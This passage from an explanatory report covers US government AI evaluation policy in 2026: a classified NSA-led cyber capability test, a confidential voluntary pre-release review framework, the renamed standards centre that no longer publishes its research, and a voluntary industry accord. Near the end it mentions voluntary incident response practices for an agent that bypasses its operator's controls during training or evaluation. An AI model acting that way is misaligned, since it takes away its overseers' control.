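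The American testing standards due on 1 August 2026 were not going to provide a public format either. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June, gave agencies 60 days for two tasks:

- They had to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it, and NIST has only a consulting role.
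- They had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and rules out using its section on these models to create a compulsory licence.

An official told Semafor that the agencies finished the framework on time, though Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). An official also confirmed to CBS News that the framework was finished, but would not describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

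In September the framework was still confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether they took part. The public knows OpenAI submitted Astra for review because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers sort results by ATT&CK technique, by outcome or in some other way.

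CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Independent en Español, says that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped appearing. The centre still produces guidance, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the centre wrote with two security agencies for cases in which an agent bypasses its operator's controls during training or evaluation. These practices help contain a range test but don't cover how to record its score.

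On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises it as a single page of commitments to safety policies, risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations. The summary mentions no common format for reporting the evaluators' findings.
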